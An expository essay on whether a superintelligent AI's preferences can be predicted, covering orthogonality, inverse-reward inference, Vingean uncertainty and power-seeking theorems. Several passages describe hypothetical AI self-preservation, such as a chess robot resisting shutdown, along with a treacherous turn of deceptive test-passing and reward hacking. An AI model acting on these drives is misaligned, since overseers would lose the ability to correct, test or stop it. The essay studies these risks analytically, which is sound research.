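# Whether a superintelligent AI's ranking of world states can be predicted in advance

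## What it would mean to know the ranking in advance

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at practically all cognitive work. Nobody has built one. If such a system existed and pursued goals, it would prefer some outcomes for the world to others, and those preferences would matter to everyone else because a very capable agent tends to get what it wants. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to predict something about these preferences using theorems, analogies, thought experiments, forecasts and measurements on present AI models. How far they can get depends first on what there is to know.

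### Rankings, utilities and goals

A world state is a complete way the world could be at a time. Where time does not matter, "outcome" means the same thing. An agent's ranking is its preference ordering over world states, from most to least preferred, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, so an agent's preferring X to Y does not imply that X is better. The entry also gives a reason to compare whole states of the world rather than single goods. Someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

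Suppose two hypothetical agents rank the same four outcomes. The steward cares a great deal about people and a little about knowledge. The pi-calculator cares only about how many decimals of pi it calculates. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses this goal to show how different an AI's goals could be from human ones.

| Outcome | Steward's utility | Pi-calculator's utility |
|---|---|---|
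| Shared: people live well, and one computer works on pi | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Quiet: people live well, and nothing works on pi | 0.9 | 0 |
| Computers: people are gone, and machines covering the planet work on pi | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Bare: people are gone, and so are the machines | 0 | 0 |

The steward ranks Shared first, then Quiet, Computers and Bare. The pi-calculator ranks Computers first and Shared far below it, and is indifferent between Quiet and Bare. The presence of people makes no difference to the number of decimals, and the pi-calculator bears them no ill will.

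The invented numbers in the table are the agents' utility functions. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher means more preferred, and it also fixes how gambles between outcomes compare: the agent weights each utility by its probability and adds up. The order alone does not do this. If the steward can swap Quiet for a gamble between Shared and Bare, it accepts only when the chance of Shared is above 90 per cent, since p × 1.0 has to exceed 0.9. The pi-calculator would give up Shared for a gamble between Computers and Bare at anything better than one chance in a thousand. Other numbers in the same order would produce other gambles, so full knowledge of an agent's preferences includes the spacing as well as the order. (Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by a positive one, changes no choice.)

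A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. The pi-calculator's final goal is to have decimals of pi. It would also want power stations, but only because it needs electricity to get the decimals. The steward might want power stations too, to supply hospitals. Someone who saw either agent building a power station would therefore learn little about its final goal.

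### Three separate questions

Debates about what a superintelligence would want often conflate three questions. The first is whether it would have a single ranking at all. Strictly speaking, a ranking covers every pair of outcomes and has no cycles, and people's preferences can fail on both counts. The second is which world states would rank high and which low. The third is what people could know about that ranking before the system exists.

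Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. If someone proved that a superintelligence must have perfectly consistent preferences, the proof would give no reason to expect the steward rather than the pi-calculator, since both have consistent preferences. A ranking could also have definite contents that nobody can discover beforehand. Or people might know part of it, such as that the agent would rather have more computing power than less, and have no idea which world state it ranks highest. Not knowing the highest-ranked state is no reason to think it would be bad for humans. That conclusion needs a further argument about which rankings are likely.

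### Unfamiliar systems in unfamiliar states

Nobody can examine a superintelligence, and present systems provide only indirect evidence about one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past human level, notes that researchers can at least extrapolate capabilities. Curves fitted to smaller models have often predicted the benchmark scores of larger ones well, but have failed in some settings. The report offers no such curve for goals, and says that the final goals of systems far beyond human level "become difficult to predict". Even having a superintelligence to examine might not help much at first. Genewein and colleagues remark that people who gave one only mundane tasks would not recognise it as a superintelligence.

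The same problem applies to its preferences. Nobody offers a system under development a real choice between Shared and Computers. Its choices are more like the one between Shared and Quiet, such as whether to calculate some decimals of pi for a person who asks, and in those cases the steward and the pi-calculator act alike. They act differently only in situations that training never included. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters.

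*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses a medical example to show how a change in conditions can limit what an observer can predict from an AI's past behaviour. An AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each works out for the patients in training. Doctors then want to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models of the disease fit the training record equally well, and both put the rate of good outcomes at 40 per cent under the first treatment and 60 per cent under the second. Once the drug fixes blood pressure, one model gives rates of 20 and 80 per cent, and the other gives 80 and 40. The AI would choose the second treatment if it had learned the one model and the first if it had learned the other, so someone who has only watched it in training cannot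 tell which it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues derive a test for when an observer can rule a decision out. In this example, the observer takes the share of training patients who had the relevant blood pressure and did well under one treatment, and adds the share who had it and did badly under the other. If the sum exceeds 1, a competent AI will not choose the other treatment. The largest sum here is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is too low to rule out either treatment. Since neither share can be larger than the frequency of that blood pressure in training, the test can never succeed for a condition that held in half the cases or fewer. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, no amount of data rules out any decision.

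All this assumes that the observer knows what the AI is maximising. But training may have left it with a proxy goal that went along with success in training and differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues find that, without some assumption about how the two goals relate, an observer can't infer from the AI's behaviour how it will act in new environments. Assuming that the proxy counts as successes at least 90 per cent of the cases that really go well narrows the possibilities somewhat, but still rules out neither treatment.

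These are worst-case limits, and the paper presents partial prediction as an achievement. The limits tighten when the observer has watched the AI in several environments or knows something about what causes what. For modest changes, they may still allow quite useful predictions. But the states that matter most in a superintelligence's ranking are among the hardest to predict, because no training run includes cases in which the system could really replace the world's people with machines.

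### Why behaviour alone does not fix a ranking

An observer who knew how an agent would act in every situation it could meet still could not infer its ranking of world states without knowing how rational the agent is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this. The paper is about machines that try to learn human preferences from human behaviour, but the proof applies to any agent whose degree of rationality is unknown to the observer.

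"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models an agent as two parts. A reward function R represents the agent's preferences by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it accounts for all the agent's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the behaviour, π, knows that p(R) = π, and has to infer both R and p.

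Any reward function at all fits. For every R and every π there is a planner that connects them, namely the one that ignores R and outputs π regardless. Scientists usually get out of this kind of difficulty with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them, and then show that the razor does not cut here. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

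−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

An agent that fills the planet with computers and calculates decimals may want as many decimals as possible and plan well, or it may want as few as possible and choose exactly wrong at every step. Both descriptions predict the same actions forever, so more observation cannot show which is correct. They differ by a pair of minus signs, which take only a few characters in any ordinary programming language, and the proof does not establish which version is shorter.

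The shortest descriptions also include some that nobody would accept. In one, the agent wants nothing and merely behaves as it does, and in another it gets full reward for whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable description of a human is longer than these because it has to specify how strong each bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what a person will pay for chocolate. This is open to challenge, because the shortest way to write down the behaviour may be to run the true planner on the true reward function. A search through short programs would then find the true pair before the empty ones, so simplicity might be enough to rule out the empty descriptions. It would not rule out the reversed pair, because putting minus signs on the true planner and reward function makes the description only slightly longer.

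Rejecting the reversed reading requires an assumption about how an agent's wants relate to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and observing the agent does not supply it. For a superintelligence, the rejection seems right, because a system that always defeated its own purposes would hardly count as intelligent, but it still depends on that assumption. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and mostly agree on them.

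Even if an observer assumes that the behaviour is expert, it reveals the reward function only up to a term that depends on the state, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Roughly, one can add a bonus for entering some state and a matching deduction for leaving it, and the agent will make all the same choices. Watching a competent agent in many differently arranged environments narrows the possible reward functions, but nobody could safely stage the environments that would distinguish the steward from the pi-calculator.

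### The orthogonality thesis

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, an AI's ranking of world states can't be predicted from its intelligence alone. The thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. He allows small exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

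Bostrom's argument relies on this narrow sense of intelligence. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which an imaginary man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his thesis requires only skill at planning, and the man could still be a superb planner.

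The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal is easy in practice. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Neither version settles how often such agents would occur, just as the fact that an English sentence can begin with any letter does not show how many begin with X. Bostrom also says that a superintelligence that values only decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That is a separate claim about engineering. It depends on the methods engineers use, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it.

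If the thesis is true, then, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts it, great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare. Some philosophers reject even this limited claim because they think a sufficiently intelligent mind would grasp moral truths and act on them. Without such an argument, a prediction about the ranking has to be based on more than the system's intelligence.

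### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Bostrom proposed three bases for prediction: the designers' competence, inheritance from a human mind, and instrumental reasons that hold for almost any final goal.

Prediction through design works if the builders can engineer a system that stably pursues the goal they chose, because anyone who knows that goal then knows what the system will pursue. Present training methods make this much less reliable, because engineers shape a large model through training instead of writing a goal into it. They train it partly on examples of human answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The rewards are stand-ins for what people want, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, and capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI that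 never finished the course in the racing game CoastRunners because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

In that case the reward itself did not capture what the designers wanted. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes such failures from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. Even a perfect reward would not prevent goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the task of setting an AI's goals so as to avoid conflict with humans "difficult, and maybe even intractable". Tests after training are of limited help, since frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently. The designers' intentions are still evidence about the goals a system ends up with, but much weaker evidence than Bostrom's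 condition requires.

Bostrom's example of inheritance was a digital copy of a particular human brain, which might keep that person's motives as its abilities grew, though he warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Language models are not copies of a particular brain, but they may inherit something more loosely from their training text, which, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes, expresses a great diversity of human goals and values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives this more weight, arguing that a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to carry its goals over wrongly into new situations. The paper reports that a language model, when asked what it would do as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, replied that it would want to save lives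 and avoid unnecessary harm.

That reply is good evidence that the model understands what people usually mean by such a request, but much weaker evidence of what a far more capable successor would rank highest. A system can predict human values without holding them, and its training text records the aims of poisoners as well as doctors. The same essay grants that a system that wanted to disempower humans would be unlikely to tell them so. Learning from human text may well make some rankings more likely than others, but nobody can yet predict a particular ranking from that text.

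Reasoning from convergent instrumental reasons is the approach most clearly still available under present training methods, because it does not require knowing the final goal. If some things, such as resources or continued operation, help with nearly every final goal, then an agent that plans well will probably seek them whatever final goal training has given it. Genewein and colleagues use the same reasoning after calling final goals hard to predict. It assumes an agent that pursues goals over time, which may not hold for the proposed systems they discuss that would only answer questions. Where the assumption holds, Bostrom expects this approach to become more useful as intelligence increases, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to see what would serve its goals. He does not extend that confidence to predicting the agent's particular actions, which might follow plans that no human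 would think of.

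## Predicting a chess program's result without its moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried a similar story, the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge came to agree. He thought that once minds greater than human ones exist, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. In a 1993 essay he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the essay in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

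IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If one of its programmers could have foreseen every move it would make, he could have beaten Kasparov by playing those moves. None of them played nearly that well, so none of them could foresee the moves. But they did know that Deep Blue would try to win, and that it would steer the game towards positions it ranked highly. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this state of knowledge *Vingean uncertainty* in an entry of that name. Someone who faces a more intelligent agent becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where they will lead.

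Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives a more everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if the friend lived on the other side of town. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, drives competently and knows the city.

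Some readers of the essay were unimpressed. One pointed out that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable place, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another compared the chess program to a thermostat, since anyone can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The thermostat is a fair comparison, and it makes the prediction less mysterious, because a result is predictable when something keeps correcting for whatever happens along the way. The pinball is different because someone who knows the probability of each bounce can work out that the ball will end up in the hole, without any idea of a goal. An observer's probabilities for each of Deep Blue's moves are not enough to predict the result of the game.

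### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose an amateur plays Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every move it could make. Her probabilities can be well calibrated even if she is a poor player, meaning that the moves she gives 5 per cent are played 5 per cent of the time. For example, if there are twenty legal moves and she gives each of them 5 per cent, her probabilities are certain to be calibrated. Now suppose she also plays RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would have written for Deep Blue in that position. The comparison comes from Arbital and goes back to a version with Kasparov in Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008).

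Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents by construction, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue.

An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. In one position, the program can play a safe move or sacrifice its queen. The amateur cannot calculate every line, but she thinks the sacrifice has a 5 per cent chance of winning by force and otherwise loses. She assumes that Deep Blue can calculate which is true and will sacrifice the queen only if it wins, so she gives that move a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue also sacrifices with a probability of 5 per cent, but it chooses at random, regardless of whether the sacrifice works.

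If Deep Blue plays the queen sacrifice, the amateur concludes that the move wins and gives up hope of winning the game. If RandomBlue plays it, she still thinks there is a 95 per cent probability that it is a blunder, and she expects to win soon.

The same reasoning applies when there are more than two moves. Let V(x) be Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after move x. The amateur expects x, but Deep Blue plays z. Deep Blue picks the move with the highest estimate, so V(z) > V(y) for every other move y, including x. That might be because x was worse than she thought. But z also had to beat all the other moves, and she had rated z poorly, so z is most likely better than she thought x was.

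The difference grows over a whole game. If RandomBlue has a 5 per cent chance of a serious blunder at each of 40 moves, the chance that it blunders at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. So the amateur's list of probabilities leaves out her belief that Deep Blue chooses moves for their effect on the result.

This depends on her ignorance of chess. If she could solve the game, she would give all her probability to moves that preserve the best possible result, and RandomBlue would play perfectly too. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* made a similar point about a Kasparov strong enough to solve chess. In some simple games, superior intelligence gives no advantage. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the game.

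A surprising move is also weak evidence unless the observer already has reason to think the player competent, because a program's odd move may be either brilliant or the result of a bug. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo unexpectedly lost the fourth game of a match it won overall. A commentary on the Future of Life Institute's website cited the loss as a reason for caution, because machine play can be partly superhuman and still have flaws that a human can exploit.

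### Optimisation power

To forecast Deep Blue's result, an observer also needs to know which side it is playing. This is easy to overlook because everyone knows it. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines knowing that Kasparov is playing but not which colour he has. An observer then can't predict whether White or Black will win. This is different from predicting a draw, because Kasparov is as strong as ever and the observer just doesn't know which side his strength will help.

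Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power makes the dependence exact. *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008, defines it for a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all outcomes).

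The unit is the bit, and each additional bit halves the size of the target. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

An agent's score depends on how the outcomes are ranked as well as on which outcome it reaches. If there are 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible outcomes, an agent that reaches the top-ranked one scores 20 bits, because only one outcome in 1,048,576 ranks at least that high. If the ranking is reversed and the world stays the same, that outcome ranks last. All the outcomes now rank at least as high, so the share is 1 and the score is −log₂(1) = 0 bits.

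The steward and the pi-calculator from the previous section show the same thing on a small scale. If each of their four outcomes counts equally, the scores are these:

| Outcome achieved | Bits under the steward's ranking | Bits under the pi-calculator's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | 1 |
| Quiet | 1 | 0 |
| Computers | 0.42 | 2 |
| Bare | 0 | 0 |

Suppose someone knows that a new system can reliably reach the top outcome out of 1,048,576, but knows nothing about its ranking and thinks each outcome equally likely to be the top one. He should then give every outcome a probability of one in 1,048,576, which is what he would have done if he had never heard of the system and thought all outcomes equally likely. Knowing how capable it is has not changed his forecast at all. If he learns the ranking, the same capability lets him name the outcome with near certainty. The method takes the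 ranking as an input, so it can't be used to find the ranking of a system whose goal nobody knows. (Capability may still make some means predictable where they serve almost any goal.)

The measure also counts outcomes as if they were equally likely without the agent, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, so that the score depends on how probable a result at least as good would have been without the agent's action. If people had a 90 per cent chance of living well anyway, a steward who achieved Quiet would score only −log₂(0.9), about 0.15 bits. This requires specifying what would have happened by default. A reader commenting on the post objected that this is most of the problem, since it amounts to knowing how hard each outcome is to reach.

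The score also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes scores about 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The 2023 post describes a version based on utilities, which measures the share of expected utility above the worst outcome that comes from results at least as good as the one achieved. This version fails because adding a terrible but impossible outcome can push the score arbitrarily close to zero.

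A high score need not mean much intelligence either. A person who happens to be standing beside a button that brings about the best possible world can score an enormous number of bits by pressing it. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. This may correct for an agent that succeeds because it has a lot of resources, but calculating the score still requires a ranking first.

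### Working backwards from results to a goal

An observer who does not know an agent's ranking can try to infer it from what the agent has brought about. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess watches a hundred of Deep Blue's games. The moves differ every time, but most games end with the opponent's king under attack and unable to escape, or with the opponent giving up. Because this short description fits many different games, the observer guesses that Deep Blue is aiming for these endings, and predicts how the next game will end without predicting its moves. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes three steps: use some of the evidence to infer the ranking, use the ranking to infer how powerful the agent is, and use both to predict something new.

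A goal inferred like this should shorten the description of what happens by more than the length of the goal itself. A coin that lands in a random-looking sequence over thirty flips might be controlled by a mind that wanted exactly that sequence, and such a mind would score 30 bits. But stating which sequence it wanted also takes about 30 bits, so including the mind adds an assumption without shortening the description of the flips. The goal "checkmate the opponent" is much more useful because one short phrase helps to predict the results of many games.

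In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson noted that any behaviour might fit some set of preferences, a difficulty much like Armstrong and Mindermann's, but added that this does not seem to be much of a problem in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things we usefully call optimisers keep the same preferences long enough for us to observe them repeatedly, and that things of one kind often have similar preferences. An observer who assumes this can make testable predictions. The assumption is reasonable for Deep Blue, and often for people.

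The procedure infers a system's goal from its actions, so it cannot be applied to a superintelligence that has not yet acted. Records of weaker systems can be used instead only if preferences stay the same as abilities grow and new options appear, and whether they do is much of what the observer wanted to find out. By the time a superintelligence had done enough for anyone to infer its goal, some of its actions might be irreversible.

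Deep Blue's programmers could infer the likely outcome of a game from the program's design before seeing the result, because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. This is an example of what Bostrom describes as prediction through design. Current training methods don't produce a comparable criterion written in code that people can read.

### Yampolskiy's unpredictability argument

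Some people go further and conclude from Vinge's barrier that minds far beyond ours are wholly inscrutable. Yampolskiy offers the closest thing to a proof of this, though his own conclusion is narrower. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

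The proof is about predicting every decision, so it does not rule out predicting most of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible. Being able to predict a system's decisions also doesn't always require being as smart as the system. Deep Blue's programmers could have learned its next move in any position by running a second copy of the program, but this would not have made them grandmasters. The proof works best for people who have to rely on their own thinking.

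More importantly, Yampolskiy's proof is about actions. He claims that exact prediction is impossible "even if we know terminal goals of the system", so his result is compatible with knowing the goals. The proof also cannot be turned into an argument about rankings by changing a few words. A person who could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, but knowing that it prefers winning to losing does not improve anyone's chess. No contradiction follows, because knowing what an agent wants does not give anyone its abilities.

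A superintelligence that revised its final goals by reflection may be an exception. Its ranking would depend on a chain of reasoning, and people might be unable to foresee the conclusion for the same reason that they can't foresee its moves. Whether an agent would revise its goals this way is a separate question. Yampolskiy also observes that in most real cases people may know a system's overall goal only vaguely. That is true and matters a great deal for the ranking, but it is an observation about how people build AI and is not part of the proof.

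Yampolskiy quotes two early replies to Vinge that claim people can predict something. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. This is sound, but physics only limits which outcomes an agent can bring about and doesn't determine which it prefers. The pi-calculator might well rank an infinite string of decimals first, though it could never have one. Bostrom suggested that the world would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of states, which he calls attractors. Each would contain as much as possible of something that the creators of the first superintelligence might value. To list the attractors, a forecaster needs to know the creators' values and assume that the machine ends up with them. Bostrom's prediction therefore has the same form as the one about Deep Blue, except that it starts from a short list of possible rankings instead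 of a known one.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher examines what follows if people do treat a superintelligence as inscrutable. He compares an argumentative move in Bostrom's work with one in the philosophy of religion. Atheists have long argued that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no greater good. A standard example is a deer that dies in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering seems to serve no greater good, so, they argue, it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reject that inference. They reply that humans understand so little of what is good and how goods depend on one another that God might have a reason humans cannot grasp.

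The corresponding debate about AI begins with a proposal to test a new system in a closed simulation and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom objects that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would behave well during the tests in order to get out, and would show its real goals only once nobody could stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. Danaher sees the same pattern in both debates, with someone arguing that we can't infer how things are from how they seem because human minds are so far below a greater one.

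Critics of sceptical theism reply that such doubt is hard to limit. According to Danaher, the philosopher Rob Lovering takes this objection furthest. Lovering argues that every argument for God's existence relies on some claim about what God would or would not do, so a theist who doubts that humans can know such things loses those arguments as well. Applied to AI, his point would undermine both confident hopes and confident fears. If nobody can know anything about what a superintelligence would prefer, nobody can know that it would cure diseases or that it would take the planet apart for materials. Danaher comes close to this point when he says that people who take the treacherous turn seriously could not be sure that an AI's early benefits were a net gain in the long run.

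Danaher draws two arguments from the comparison and does not choose between them. The first is that the treacherous turn commits people to absurd suspicions, such as that IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson may already be hiding its abilities. He likens this to David Hume's observation that past sunrises cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone rightly ignores in daily life. The second is that the suspicion is justified, and people should be more worried than even Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether. He thinks the debate needs a standard for deciding which possibilities to take seriously.

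The comparison with Hume seems hasty, because an agent that wants to be released has a reason to behave differently when people are watching, and the sun has none. The treacherous turn is the same kind of forecast as the one about Deep Blue. Anyone who makes it assumes that the agent has a goal and enough skill, and infers that the agent will do what leads to the goal, which in a test means behaving well. This inference does not require the agent's mind to be beyond human understanding.

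Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to be a steward or a pi-calculator. If both are clever enough to pass every time, a pass leaves the odds at one to one. If the pi-calculator is clumsy and gives itself away in nine tests out of ten, a pass raises the odds in favour of the steward to ten to one. So tests are informative about systems that could not keep up a deception, such as Watson, but become less informative as systems get better at deceiving. Now that frontier systems often recognise tests, the treacherous turn seems less outlandish than it did in 2015. Even in the worst case, though, a pass leaves the tester's odds unchanged, so it is not evidence that the system is hostile.

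## Goals that are useful under almost any ranking

Passing a test in order to be released would help both the steward and the pi-calculator. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals like this one. The claim began as a short list of examples, with an informal argument for each. Computer scientists and philosophers have since tried to prove it, and their proofs support some examples much better than others.

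### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

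The robot can't play chess once somebody turns it off. Letting people do so is therefore very bad by its own values, and it will try to stop them, even if it doesn't fear death or value its existence for its own sake. It has a similar reason to protect its current goal, because it would play less chess in future if it came to want something else.

Omohundro allows some exceptions to goal preservation. If an agent's utility function rewards it for the time its stored utility function is zero, its best option is to overwrite that function with zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. In a conflict with other agents, an agent might give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms it, then show its opponents that it has done so in order to deter them.

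Self-improvement is useful to a chess-playing robot because a better algorithm improves its play in every later game. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by making the robot averse to changing its own code, since it might build a second program to do the altered computations. More space, time, energy and matter would also let the robot play more chess or play it better, and he thinks such resources would help with almost any goal. The goal of playing chess gives the robot no reason to avoid hurting others when it acquires these resources.

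Bostrom's 2012 list has the same four items (survival, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement and resources) and adds better technology. His thesis is that these would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. The thesis allows exceptions, and they are easy to find. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. One such example does not refute a claim about most goals, but testing that claim requires a definition of "most".

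### A tree with four outcomes

Suppose people are about to switch off an AI. If it lets them, the result is Quiet, in which people live well and nothing works on pi. If it stays on, it can bring about whichever of Shared, Computers and Bare it prefers. An observer knows these options but nothing about how the AI ranks them, so he treats its utilities for the four outcomes as independent draws from one distribution, with no chance of a tie.

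Each of the four outcomes then has a 1/4 probability of being the AI's favourite. Three of them are on the branch where the AI stays on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. Counting the possible rankings gives the same result. The four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways, and each comes first in 6 of them, so an outcome on that branch comes first in 18 of the 24. If the branch had n outcomes instead of three, the probability would be n/(n + 1).

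The steward stays on to bring about Shared, and the pi-calculator stays on to bring about Computers. Only an agent that ranks Quiet first accepts shutdown.

The 3/4 figure requires symmetry, meaning that exchanging utilities between outcomes leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it doesn't require independent draws. Suppose training breaks this symmetry by making the AI likely to value Quiet, so that Quiet's utility is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the other three utilities from 0 to 0.5. Half the time, Quiet's utility is above 0.5, so Quiet is the best outcome. The other half of the time, all four utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5, so staying on is better with probability 3/4. Overall, staying on is better with probability 3/8, so the AI will now probably accept shutdown.

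The probability of staying on also falls if the outcomes on the larger branch are close variants of one another. If the AI always values Shared, Computers and Bare equally, they count as one outcome, and the probability is 1/2. If training reliably produced agents that rank Quiet first, the probability would be zero however many outcomes the other branch had.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove results of this kind for environments with many steps. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which fixes the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R gives every state a number. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count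 for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards, and V*(s) is that maximum for an agent starting in state s.

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

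The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If all rewards come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that offers a free choice of three permanent outcomes has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action seeks power under this definition if it leads to states with more POWER than the alternative, as staying on does in the tree.

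Their theorems depend on a symmetry in the environment. Each action leaves the agent with a set of possible futures, each described by how much time the agent would spend in each state. If relabelling the states turns the possibilities after action A into some of the possibilities after action B, then B is optimal for at least as many reward functions as A. In the tree, if the agent cares only about where it ends up, swapping the labels "Quiet" and "Shared" turns shutdown into one of the three options on the other branch. According to Turner and colleagues, many environments in which something can shut down or destroy the agent have this kind of symmetry. The agent must also care about the future. With γ = 0 it considers only the next state, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, having more options later makes no difference to its choice.

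Turner and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the distribution of reward functions. If only shutdown ever earns a reward, shutdown has the most POWER of any state. They therefore state their main results by counting reward functions instead of assigning them probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the video-game character Pac-Man, who can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Three different utilities, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is the best outcome in two of these arrangements, and survival is best in the other four. "Most" means that a majority like this holds for every set of arrangements produced this way, whatever the utilities are.

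The 2022 paper also drops the assumption that the agent behaves optimally, and requires only that shuffling the agent's settings can redirect its choice. In the four-outcome tree, swapping the utility of Quiet with that of each of the other three outcomes in turn converts any ranking that leads to shutdown into three new rankings that favour staying on. Different starting rankings never produce the same new one, so the rankings that favour staying on outnumber the others by at least three to one. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, in general, n such swaps give a ratio of at least n to one.

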